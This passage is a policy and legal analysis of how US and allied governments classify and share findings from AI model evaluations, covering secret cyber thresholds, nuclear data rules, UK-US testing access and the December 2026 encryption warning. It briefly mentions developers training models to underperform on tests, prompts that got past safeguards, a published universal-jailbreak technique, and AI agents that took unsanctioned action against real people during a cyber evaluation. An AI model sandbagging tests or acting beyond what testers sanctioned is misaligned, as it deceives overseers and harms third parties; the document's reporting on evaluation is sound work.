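The reports on Chinese models have also become narrower. In an August letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship, although the administration had told it in the AI plan to study both. The GLM-5.2 report indeed covers only capabilities, security and safeguards. Possible reasons include secrecy and disorder at CAISI, where one head lost the job after four days in April and the next resigned in July.

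CAISI is publishing mainly about the models that other countries can most easily check for themselves, so a foreign government learns less from its reports than it might expect from their length. Any competent institute can download GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and repeat much of CAISI's work. No foreign institute can do that with an unreleased American model unless the developer grants it access.

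### What a secret threshold hides

If the NSA announced that a model was now a covered frontier model, other governments would learn only that it had reached some score on some set of cyber tasks. The NSA's test presumably differs from CAISI's, but CAISI's figures show how little this would reveal about the model's abilities. On ExploitBench, a threshold of 20 would cover all four models in the table, while a threshold of 50 would cover only Mythos Preview. The choice of tasks matters as much as the threshold. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by more than 16 points on ExploitBench but trails it by about 5 points on CTF-Archive, where the gap is small enough to be chance. On CTF-Archive, a threshold of 50 would cover both models.

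The absence of a public designation is even harder to interpret. The model may have scored below the threshold, its developer may never have submitted it, or the NSA may have designated it without announcing it. It may also be one of the cheaper open models that the plan reportedly exempts. If designations became more frequent over a year, outsiders couldn't tell whether models had improved or the NSA had lowered the threshold.

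Announcing which models are designated gradually reveals a secret threshold. If the NSA designated Mythos Preview but tested GPT-5.5 and left it out, an outsider who assumed that the NSA's test resembled ExploitBench would place the threshold between about 41 and 57. Each further announcement would narrow the range. A government that considers the threshold sensitive therefore has a reason to keep its designations secret too, and then other countries would not know which models concerned it.

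### Whether the threshold needs to be secret

Developers can train a model on a published test, and the GLM-5.2 report offers some evidence that this affects results. Z.ai placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests. On a software test whose questions CAISI wrote and kept private, CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 also trails GPT-5.5 by only 6 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified but by 36 on the private PortBench. These results don't prove that Z.ai trained on the public questions, because the two tests measure different skills and the gap with Opus 4.8 grows only from 12 points to 19. Still, a government would be unwise to rely on a cyber test whose questions developers can read in advance.

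But CAISI dealt with this problem without classifying anything. It kept PortBench's questions private and published what the test measures, how it computes the score and how each model did. An NSA test might need more protection because it could include flaws in real software that the NSA knows about and the manufacturers do not, which would make the test very hard to train for and very harmful to publish. That would justify classifying the tasks, but would not by itself justify hiding how many of them a model must complete to count as dangerous.

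The other argument for secrecy is that publication helps attackers. Hickok (2026), who opposes the order, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. This, too, is mainly a reason to keep the tasks secret. OpenAI publishes the wording of its "Critical" cyber threshold, and an attacker learns little from reading it.

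A precise number would be more useful to a developer that wanted to avoid designation. The developer could keep the model just below the threshold, or train it to do badly on anything that looked like a test. But under a voluntary scheme, such a developer can simply not submit the model. If Congress made the review compulsory, the case for keeping the number secret would be stronger, because gaming the test would then be the easiest way to avoid designation.

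Secrecy also creates problems for honest developers. Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, warns that staff without a security clearance may not learn how their own model scored. They would then have to fix a weakness without knowing what it was. Her larger complaint is about accountability, since the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators publish their criteria and outsiders can eventually examine the records.

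The comparison with drug trials is only partly fair, because the records of a failed trial can't help anyone break into a computer system. It works better for criteria and procedures than for results. Hickok predicted in June that freedom-of-information requests would not obtain the benchmark's criteria or results. The government has since withheld the procedural framework as well.

Some supporters of the NSA's role also want more openness. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, called the NSA's expertise critical in a June letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026) and asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. CAISI's actions since then fit the second reason. The first reason applies equally to American models, but CAISI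 would have to remove commercial and classified details before publishing reports on them, and Budd did not say how much of a report should remain.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes keeping the benchmark classified but changing who checks it. It objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon. These centres already work on secret projects for the Defense Department and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. NIST would separately publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision.

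This would probably catch technical errors, such as a badly marked task or a threshold that doesn't match the danger it is meant to represent. It would do less to reassure a foreign government, because the centres depend on funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A government that suspected Washington of treating American companies leniently would suspect a Pentagon contractor of the same. An outside check would also help other countries only if they were told that it had happened and whether the assessors had agreed with the NSA.

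Hickok doubts that many foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. Britain publicly backed the encryption warning of December 2026, which suggests that their trust depends on what the NSA tells them. A warning about technology that the United States itself uses is easier to believe because it embarrasses Washington. An assurance that an American model is below a secret threshold would help an American company sell the model, so other governments would have more reason to ask where the threshold was.

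## The rules that decide who may receive a classified finding

Whether the NSA can tell a foreign government where it has set its threshold depends partly on which law made the information secret. A presidential order governs most American secrets, and the President can rewrite it or direct a release under it. Congress wrote the rules for nuclear-weapons data and for intelligence that goes to the United Nations, so officials have to use the routes those statutes provide or ask for a new law.

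### What an official may classify

Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets four conditions for classifying ordinary national-security information:

- The person deciding has original classification authority. The President and Vice President have it, as do the agency heads and officials whom the President designates, and they can delegate it in writing.
- The US government owns or controls the information, or produced it or had it produced.
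- The information concerns one of eight listed subjects.
- The official can identify or describe the damage that unauthorised disclosure could be expected to do.

The subjects include weapons of mass destruction, cryptology, intelligence sources and system vulnerabilities, so nearly any serious nuclear, biological or cyber test would qualify. The second condition excludes much more. A developer that tests its own model with its own staff and money produces information that the government neither owns nor controls, however dangerous it is. The company can normally send those results to a foreign institute, subject to export controls. If CAISI or the NNSA runs the same test, or pays the company to run it, an official can classify the results, even if they are identical to the company's own.

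The order lists cryptology as a subject that can be classified, so the government could classify its own analysis of the encryption flaws of December 2026. But OpenAI and Anthropic found the flaws with their own models, so on an ordinary reading the order would not cover the companies' files.

Evaluators usually work from material that somebody else has classified and seldom make an original decision to classify. The order requires anyone who paraphrases or summarises such material to carry its markings over to the new document, so a CAISI analyst can't produce a shareable version of an NNSA report just by rewriting it in general terms. Someone has to check the new text against the classification guide, which lists what information about a subject is classified, and confirm that none of it remains. The order also requires authors to put a small amount of classified material in a separate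 addendum whenever practicable, so that the main text can be shared more widely.

Officials may not classify information to avoid embarrassment or to restrain competition, and they must leave it unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need. A foreign agency can do little to enforce these limits. The formal procedure for challenging a classification is for people who already have authorised access, and a foreign government can't use the order's declassification review to request records from an intelligence agency. The Trade Secrets Act separately makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a developer's trade secrets without legal authority, so the ban on classifying information to restrain competition doesn't make those secrets free to share.

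The order requires the classifying official to set a date or event at which the secrecy ends. For a cyber finding, that event could be the manufacturer's release of a fix for the software flaw, after which the account of the flaw would be declassified automatically. If the official can't choose an earlier point, the default is 10 years, which can be extended to 25. Key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for longer.

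### When unclassified pieces become secret together

The order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the conditions for classification and that the individual items do not reveal. A government biology test could meet this description even if every method in it has already been published.

Sanitised findings can together reveal information that none of them reveals alone. Suppose an institute tells one recipient that a model answered seven of ten nuclear questions correctly. It later leaves out the most sensitive question for a second recipient and reports six of nine. Anyone who sees both versions can subtract one from the other and learn that the model answered the sensitive question correctly, even though each version might have passed review on its own. An institute therefore has to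 check each new version against everything it has already released, including versions sent to other recipients.

In most classified documents, authors mark each paragraph with its own classification level, so a reviewer can remove the classified ones. The Energy Department's rules forbid paragraph markings on a compilation of nuclear-weapons data that is classified as a compilation, because the sensitive information lies in how the material was selected or arranged. An institute that wanted to release a few harmless paragraphs from one would have to ask for a new review.

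### Nuclear-weapons data and the output of a model

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes data that the government has removed from the category. The definition doesn't depend on who produced the data or how, so if a model derived a warhead detail from public physics, its output could in principle be Restricted Data as soon as it was generated.

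Under the department's regulations, set out in the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition is presumed secret only until the department's Director of Classification makes a decision. To keep it secret, the Director must find that its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the common defence and security. The criteria include whether the information would help terrorists develop a weapon, and whether it is so widely known that classifying it would damage the credibility of the system. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives are presumed secret, while basic physics, chemistry and mathematics are presumed not to be.

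A separate procedure applies to a company's own discoveries. If someone in the United States generates information without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it as Restricted Data. The decision must be in writing, and the department must publish a notice of it. It is unclear whether the presumption of secrecy applies to a company's model output while the Secretary is deciding, but the rules require anyone who plans to publish potential Restricted Data to have the department review it first. In a test run by the NNSA, the presumption applies from the start because the government produced the output.

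Cleared specialists also may not comment on the accuracy of public information that they suspect is Restricted Data. Suppose an international agency tested a downloadable model on nuclear questions, published the replies, and asked an NNSA scientist which were correct. The scientist would have to refuse, even though the agency had generated the replies itself. An agency without weapons specialists therefore can't avoid the secrecy rules by testing a model itself, because it would still need someone to grade the answers.

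These regulations may change sooner than the Act, which has no expiry date. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would make the regulations expire five years after 13 July 2026 unless the Secretary extends them.

### The partners that Congress allows

Under the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* provision, which is section 141 of the Act, the government may exchange Restricted Data with other nations only as section 144 authorises. That limit is to last until there are "effective and enforceable international safeguards" against destructive uses of atomic energy. Section 144, which follows *Access to Restricted Data* in the U.S. Code, allows four kinds of cooperation:

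| Part of section 144 | Who may receive the data | Permitted purposes |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Another nation | Civil reactors, nuclear materials, health and safety, but no weapons design |
| (b) | Another nation, or a regional defence organisation to which the United States belongs | Defence plans, training, judging potential enemies' capabilities, compatible delivery systems |
| (c) | Another nation, which for weapons data must already have made substantial progress on atomic weapons | Improving that nation's weapons, and work on military reactors |
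| (d) | Another nation | Accounting for weapons and materials, verifying a treaty, setting international standards for classifying weapons data |

Every kind of exchange requires a formal agreement under section 123, the U.S. Code's *Cooperation with other nations* provision. For all but civil exchanges, section 144 also requires a determination that the exchange poses no unreasonable risk to defence and security.

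An international AI agency open to all states is neither a nation nor a regional defence organisation, so it could not receive Restricted Data under any of these headings. Treaty verification comes closest, because the text doesn't limit it to nuclear treaties and a lawyer could argue that a treaty on AI would count. Even then, the United States could share the data only with individual nations, and it would need an agreement with each one.

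Britain has the widest access. The Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) describes the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement as the most comprehensive agreement of its kind that the United States has with any country. Biden sent Congress the latest amendment with his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting an Amendment to the 1958 Agreement* (2024). It took effect on 14 November 2024, according to the catalogue entry for ECU Libraries' *Agreement between the United States of America and the United Kingdom* (2024).

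The amended text, *Agreement Between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2024), doesn't mention AI, but its permitted purposes now expressly include support for "nuclear threat reduction capabilities". The Department of Energy describes that mission as keeping nuclear materials from non-state actors and countering terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. A test of whether a model could help terrorists build a bomb would plausibly fit this purpose.

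Even Britain, the closest US ally and a country with its own weapons scientists, would receive such a finding under tight conditions. The United States could specify which categories of people may see it. Britain could not pass it to another nation or an international organisation unless the United States authorised this or told Britain that it had already shared the same information with that recipient. The United States would also give no warranty that the information was accurate or complete, so Britain would have no legal claim against it if the finding turned out to be wrong.

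NATO has a separate agreement on atomic information, dating from 1964. It requires NATO and its members to give the information full security protection (Overheid.nl, 1965) and restricts its use to NATO defence plans and activities and the development of delivery systems (Likumi.lv). New members of the alliance don't get access automatically. The White House (2013) sent Congress a proposed agreement to cover Croatia alone, and Finland ratified the agreement in June 2024, more than a year after it joined NATO (Verdragenbank, *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty*). If close military allies need a formal agreement to get access, a global body could hardly expect to get it by administrative decision.

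### Originator control and release markings

For secrets other than nuclear-weapons data, a US agency may pass classified information to another US agency without asking the originator, as long as the recipients are cleared and need to know it. The originator can prevent this by marking the document as requiring its permission. Intelligence agencies use the marking ORCON, for "originator controlled".

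The agency that holds information needs a legal basis before sending it abroad. This can be a statute, Obama's order or a directive under it, an instruction from the President, or the originating agency's consent. The order treats an international organisation of governments as a foreign government for this purpose, so it doesn't bar an international AI agency from receiving secret findings. The President could direct a release that the originating agency opposed.

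Two markings show whether the originator allows foreign release. NOFORN means no foreign government, international organisation or foreign national may have the information. REL TO is followed by a list of permitted recipients, so "REL TO USA, GBR" allows release to Britain and no other foreign recipient. A single NOFORN paragraph normally makes the whole document NOFORN until someone removes that paragraph, so one sentence about an intelligence source could delay the sharing of a long report on a model.

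The National Disclosure Policy governs the release of classified military information to foreign recipients. Officials must find that the release fits US foreign policy and military objectives, that the recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does, and that the United States will get a benefit at least equal to the information's value. A committee from several departments considers exceptions. A warning about a dangerous model could easily meet the benefit test, since an ally that strengthens its defences may also protect American networks. An agency with no security system would fail the protection test. The Director of National Intelligence has separate rules for intelligence. Officials cannot use either set of rules to release Restricted Data, because the Atomic Energy Act takes precedence over the classification order.

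An emergency procedure lets an agency head disclose classified information to otherwise ineligible individuals if there is an imminent threat to life or the defence of the homeland requires it. The agency must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and the information stays classified. An urgent warning about an attack in progress might qualify, but routine reporting of test results would not.

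### Intelligence for the United Nations

Section 3047 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in 1996, bars the government from giving US intelligence information to the United Nations, organisations affiliated with it, or their officials and employees unless the President certifies two things to the foreign affairs and intelligence committees of both houses. The first is that the Director of National Intelligence, in consultation with the Secretaries of State and Defense, has established and implemented procedures to protect the sources and methods behind the information. The second is that the Director has worked with the UN to make sure the procedures are implemented there.

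The President can waive this requirement by certifying in writing that providing the information is in the national security interests of the United States. The President cannot delegate either task. Congress also required an annual report on the types and volume of intelligence provided, until it repealed that duty in 2010. So the statute sets a condition on sharing rather than banning it, although each waiver could take up the President's own time.

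The section doesn't define "intelligence information" or "affiliated". A score from a CAISI test is not obviously intelligence. An NSA assessment might be, and a threat scenario built on reports from agents almost certainly would be. An AI agency that grew out of Guterres's proposals would probably be part of the UN or affiliated with it. States could avoid the statute by creating the agency under a separate treaty with no UN connection, but the other American rules would still apply.

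### British and European rules

In Britain, the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for officials to disclose certain damaging information about defence or international relations without lawful authority. It also covers confidential information that Britain received from another state, so an official who leaked an American AI finding could go to prison for up to two years. The National Security Act 2023 sets penalties of up to life in prison for disclosing protected information to benefit a foreign power. Both Acts allow authorised releases, so the government can choose to share its own findings.

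Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a member state does not have to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this article narrowly and expects governments to justify relying on it. Even so, France or Germany would have a strong case for refusing to give the European Commission the details of a nuclear-related AI evaluation.

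The EU AI Act leaves national security to the member states. Its confidentiality rules, in Article 78, mainly cover what regulators learn from companies, including trade secrets and source code, though they also protect national security interests. The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. The article has no equivalent provision for an international agency, so the EU would probably need another legal basis to share with one.

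### Why an international body is a hard recipient

NATO can handle classified material because each member vets its own citizens and the other members accept the result. A new AI agency would have no clearance system of its own. If it copied NATO's, the United States would be relying on Russia and China to decide which of their citizens could be trusted with American secrets. The United States could not easily vet those people itself, since its investigators would need the cooperation of those same governments. Section 145 of the Atomic Energy Act requires an investigation of a person's "character, associations, and loyalty" before that person gets access to Restricted Data.

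Loyalty is a difficult standard to apply to international civil servants. The UN Charter forbids them to take instructions from any government, including their own. But China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and China might reasonably suspect American staff of helping the CIA. The agency could keep sensitive files from staff of rival states, but those states would then have less reason to accept its conclusions.

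International staff also usually have immunity from prosecution for their official acts. If a UN employee disclosed an American secret in an official report, the United States would have to ask the Secretary-General to waive that immunity before it could prosecute. A government deciding whether to share a weapons finding has to assume it may be unable to punish a leak.

Even if every employee of the agency were trustworthy, its member states might claim the same access to classified findings as its staff. A board asked to approve action against a company would want to read what the staff had read, and a state accused of breaking a treaty would have an even stronger claim. An agency could promise in its founding treaty to keep suppliers' information from its members, but it would then be asking them to accept conclusions they couldn't check. These difficulties don't rule out sharing altogether,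 since nuclear inspectors have received intelligence from governments in spite of them.

### One finding and three recipients

Suppose that CAISI and the NNSA test an unreleased American model and conclude that it would give a small team serious help with one step in building a nuclear weapon. The model answered seven of ten questions correctly. The file contains the marked answers, which are Restricted Data, and a threat scenario based on a CIA report, marked NOFORN and ORCON. It also includes the prompts that got past the model's refusals, which the developer regards as a trade secret. The score and the conclusion are Secret. Washington wants to tell Britain, then a group of institutes in Canada, Finland and Japan, and finally an agency open to all states. A plausible outcome would be:

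| Part of the file | Britain | The three allied institutes | Agency open to all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked answers | Yes, through defence nuclear channels | No | No |
| Threat scenario | If the CIA agrees | A general description of the attacker | "A small team", at most |
| Prompts | If the developer agrees | An outline, if the developer agrees | A statement that testers got past the safeguards |
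| Score | Yes | A broad range, if it reveals no weapons data | No |
| Conclusion | In full | Without the step that the model helps with | One or two unclassified sentences |

The Mutual Defence Agreement with Britain covers the marked answers, provided both governments determine that the exchange is necessary for one of the agreement's purposes. For the United States, the Secretaries of Defense and Energy exercise the President's authority to approve such cooperation. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it could not send the answers on its own. The CIA would have to replace its NOFORN marking with one that allows release to Britain, or the NNSA would have to cut the scenario. The developer would also have to agree, unless its contract with CAISI already permits sharing with allies.

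The answers would probably go first to the Ministry of Defence, which runs Britain's nuclear weapons programme. AISI could see them only if the American conditions allowed it. The agreement also generally limits the use of shared information to defence plans, including the assessment of potential enemies. AISI might therefore need fresh permission from Washington before using the marked answers to make a developer improve its safeguards.

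Canada, Finland and Japan have different rights to nuclear information. Canada has its own defence agreement with the United States that covers Restricted Data, and Finland belongs to the NATO agreement, but Japan has only a civil nuclear agreement, which can't cover weapons design. The NATO agreement's limits on use would make it a poor basis for sharing with a civilian AI institute. The United States could prepare a different version of a finding for each country, but a joint discussion needs a common text, and the United States would have to remove all Restricted Data from it.

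The Energy Department would need to confirm that the remaining text did not reveal such data, even indirectly. Naming the step that the model helps with could reveal it. If the score and conclusion were still Secret, officials could mark the report for release to the three countries, provided each had suitable security arrangements and the institutes had staff cleared to read it. The CIA would have to approve even a general description of the attacker if it drew on the agency's report. If British scientists had added their own analysis, the British government would have to consent too. Under the order, information that a foreign government supplied in confidence counts as that government's information, and its unauthorized disclosure is presumed to harm US national security.

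No agreement can allow Restricted Data to be shared with an agency open to all states, so the Energy Department would have to remove the data from a finding or declassify it first. The Atomic Energy Act allows declassification only if the department finds that the data can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". Anything derived from weapons data would therefore have to be safe to publish before the agency could see it, even if the agency promised to keep it confidential.

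The President could direct the release of the rest of the Secret material under the order. If any of it was US intelligence and the agency was affiliated with the UN, the President would also have to make the certification to Congress or sign a waiver. In practice, officials would probably remove the intelligence and release an unclassified text. The developer would have to agree to let the text name its model, and any ally whose work the text drew on would have to approve it. Reviewers would then compare the text with the versions that Britain and the three institutes had received, to make sure the differences didn't reveal what officials had removed.

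The agency might receive only a statement that US government tests had found serious nuclear uplift in an unreleased model. A president could share much more about a cyber or biological finding by issuing instructions under the order. Sharing the nuclear answers would require Congress to add international organisations to the list of recipients in section 144.

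## What national institutes share with one another today

In practice, governments have shared mainly methods and software with multilateral groups. They have shared findings about unreleased models with only a few close allies, and in September 2026 the US government made even Britain wait for them.

### The International Network and the joint tests

The main multilateral group is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The Network took its present name in December 2025, when Britain's AISI became its coordinator.

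*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) reports that at the first meeting the members promised to share, "as appropriate", research findings, results of domestic evaluations, ways of interpreting tests, and technical tools. As in Executive Order 14409, those two words let whoever holds the information decide whether to share it.

Most of the Network's output concerns methods. It published a list of key practices and open questions in AI measurement in February 2026, and its members met in Seoul that July to continue the work, according to AISI.

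The Network's joint tests have not covered weapons. The early ones, in late 2024 and early 2025, covered general knowledge, invented answers and performance in different languages. An exercise that AISI reported in July 2025 tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools, for fraud, cyber threats and leaks of the personal or company data they handle. No public summary of these exercises mentions classified material. The members have no common system of security clearances, so a test that used such material would have had to exclude some of them.

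Britain and the United States have gone further as a pair. In April 2024 their institutes agreed to test models together and to share research and model access. They planned at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, according to IT Pro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. By the end of the year they had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The published results covered biology, cyber attacks and software development, but not nuclear weapons.

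The NNSA was running secret nuclear tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet during the same months, but there is no public sign that AISI saw the findings. The public record is less clear on whether the joint tests involved classified material in biology or cyber, because either government could have used intelligence to choose the questions without mentioning it.

From then until late October 2026, AISI announced only one more joint test with the Americans, a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The assessment, published in July 2026, found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. Cooperation is easier on a model like this because neither institute depends on its developer for early access.

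The two institutes now get many of their models directly from developers. Microsoft signed agreements with both in May 2026, as it announced in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. An institute with its own access to a model can assess the model's cyber abilities without seeing another government's secret file. But this access depends on the developer's goodwill and on the developer's government not objecting.

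### Thurnherr's framework

Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what is "appropriate". It applies to information that would be useful to share because it builds consensus, trust or capacity among the Network's members. An official then asks two questions:

- Could the information include sensitive proprietary material, meaning something that a company owns and wants to protect?
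- If it leaked, could it advance AI capabilities or increase national-security risks?

If both answers are no, the institute shares the information with the Network by default. If either answer is yes, it doesn't share the information with the Network for now, although it might still tell a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, officials decide case by case.

| Tier | Examples | What has happened since |
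|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons in running an institute | The Network and its members publish much of this for anyone to use |
| Decide case by case | Detailed evaluation methods, results shared after a model's release, capability forecasts, unfinished research | AISI has published detailed results, and some attack methods |
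| Keep from the Network, perhaps tell an ally | Results shared before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of break-ins at AI companies | Britain and the United States tested two unreleased models together in 2024, but in 2026 the White House asked developers to make Britain wait |

Detailed evaluation methods are in the middle tier because they can include ways of eliciting a dangerous capability. Another institute needs these methods to run the test properly, but an attacker could use them to misuse the model. Pre-release results are in the most restricted tier because a leak could help the developer's competitors or a rival state. Companies might also stop cooperating voluntarily if an institute shared their information.

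The framework predicts the first tier well. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST invites the public to comment on a draft guide to uplift tests, and AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Governments risk little by sharing these tools, since other institutes can use them without learning any evaluation results.

AISI has shared middle-tier information more openly than the framework requires. In February 2026 it published an automated technique for producing "universal jailbreaks", which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. It also published its December cyber-range results, although the framework would have called for careful thought before sharing them even within the Network. Thurnherr's list omits one benefit of this openness, which is that developers who learn of an attack can strengthen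 their defences against it.

The framework handles a model's release less well. Thurnherr moves test results from the strictest tier to the middle one once the model is out, which makes sense for commercial secrets. But release can make a leaked weapons finding more dangerous, because an attacker who learns that a model is good at designing pathogens can then try that model, which they couldn't do before. Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are too broad and that results on one topic may be much more sensitive than results on another. A revised version could sort results by who has access to the model as well as by whether it has been released.

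It also treats sharing as the institute's own choice, but under originator control, the institute may need another agency's consent. An official could answer both of Thurnherr's questions correctly and still lack the authority to send the document.

Thurnherr also warns against sharing too much. If every institute uses the same methods, research becomes a "monoculture" and a mistake in one test goes unnoticed everywhere. This matters especially to an international agency, because two institutes that reach the same conclusion with their own questions give it better evidence than two that ran the same questions, even though the second pair cooperated more closely.

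### Britain has to wait

Thurnherr thought that trusted allies might share access to unreleased models with each other, but in September 2026 the White House objected even to that. Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

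The policy's stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior administration official told Politico that the policy applied "because they're American companies" and had covered every new frontier model. It can't have covered every model in 2024, when the two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together before release, but the official may have meant only the current administration.

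Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI earlier in September. It said that only a set of US organisations had the model, and that it was working with the government to give more partners access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. Once these models were on sale, AISI could use them like any customer. But it had lost the chance to warn anyone before release, and it still needed the developers' help to test versions with reduced safeguards.

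As reported, this was a request, not an order, but Anthropic had good reason to comply after the Commerce Department's directive in June. Nobody has reported that the government classified the September models, so the episode shows that the government can control what an ally sees without using the secrecy rules.

One reasonable argument for caution about who handles such models is that each additional tester is another place where an accident could happen. AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. On 1 October, it announced security changes to its testing. However, the American official didn't cite the risk of accidents as the reason, and US agencies testing the same models would also face it.

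The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give AISI early access. Neither Trump's representatives nor the companies had responded to the report when The Straits Times carried a Reuters story on it, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it in November is better evidence of the change.

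The hold on new models seems to have lasted weeks rather than months. Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners and has what Bloomberg describes as the world's best-funded government AI body, so an international agency with rival states among its members should expect a longer wait. It also should not assume that a developer will keep a promise of access if the US government objects.

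Two days after the Telegraph's report, Britain and Canada renewed an AI partnership that dates from 2024. They will send sensitive reporting through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose intelligence agencies have exchanged secrets for decades. Separately, the two countries' AI institutes will hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. They will explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges but have not committed to them.

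This is probably a sensible division, since the Five Eyes already have secure networks and cleared staff. But it means a secret British finding could reach Canada's intelligence agencies without reaching the Canadians who know how to test a model. Countries outside the alliance don't have this channel. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security in June 2026, which AISI describes as a commitment to collaborate on understanding and managing the risks, but a German evaluator would need another way to get the classified part of a British result.

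### The encryption warning of December 2026

The encryption discovery of December 2026 is the clearest public case of a secret finding from AI tests reaching an ally. Anthropic and OpenAI date their discoveries only to "recent months" and say they told the US government promptly.

On 30 November, Anthropic published research on a theoretical quantum attack against post-quantum cryptography, the newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. In its warning two days later, the NSA called the companies' separate discoveries, together with existing worries about quantum computers, a "significant threat". But in a joint statement with two other US offices the same day, it said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

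These two descriptions can both be true. An adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, so a flaw that nobody can yet exploit widely may still justify quick action. But a reader who saw only one of the statements could have been either alarmed or reassured. Many people also assumed that Anthropic's research was the discovery in question. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but thought businesses should still adopt the new algorithms quickly.

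Britain cleared up part of the confusion on 3 December, when Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC, whom Martin quotes, confirmed the discovery and said that it was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's published research. He would not say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office also said that Britain agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

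NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, posted a statement late that day without naming any algorithms or giving technical details. When Anthropic and OpenAI came forward on 5 December, they added that the weaknesses had always existed and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

By then the public knew that two governments considered the flaws real, and that moving to the new standards would avoid them. It could not check which algorithms were affected, how much computing power an attack would need, how long the US government had known, or how far the companies' models had worked on their own.

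The number of independent confirmations is also uncertain. The NCSC may have relied on the American account, and the two companies that separately found weaknesses haven't said whether they found the same ones. If they did, their results support each other; otherwise, each finding rests on one company's work and whatever checking the governments did.

University cryptographers would normally settle such questions, but most have said little in public. The security researcher Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. If they spoke out, they would risk losing access to information about the most important event of their careers. This left the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, as the most useful source of technical information. One academic who did comment, Edoardo Persichetti of Florida Atlantic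 University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

Outsiders looked in the agencies' guidance for clues about which algorithms were broken. The NSA advised operators of sensitive networks to find and remove several encryption methods that the government had not approved, including some that many websites use. Being on that list is weak evidence that a method was broken, because the NSA had reason to want unapproved methods off those networks anyway.

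The warning was still useful because the remedy didn't depend on the secret. An organisation that moves its systems to the post-quantum standards avoids the flaws, whichever older algorithms contain them. The NSA could therefore tell operators to list where they use older encryption and to buy equipment that can accept new algorithms, without describing the discovery. A finding that a model helps people build nuclear weapons has no such general remedy. Someone has to restrict that model or improve its safeguards, and other governments can do little with a warning that doesn't name it.

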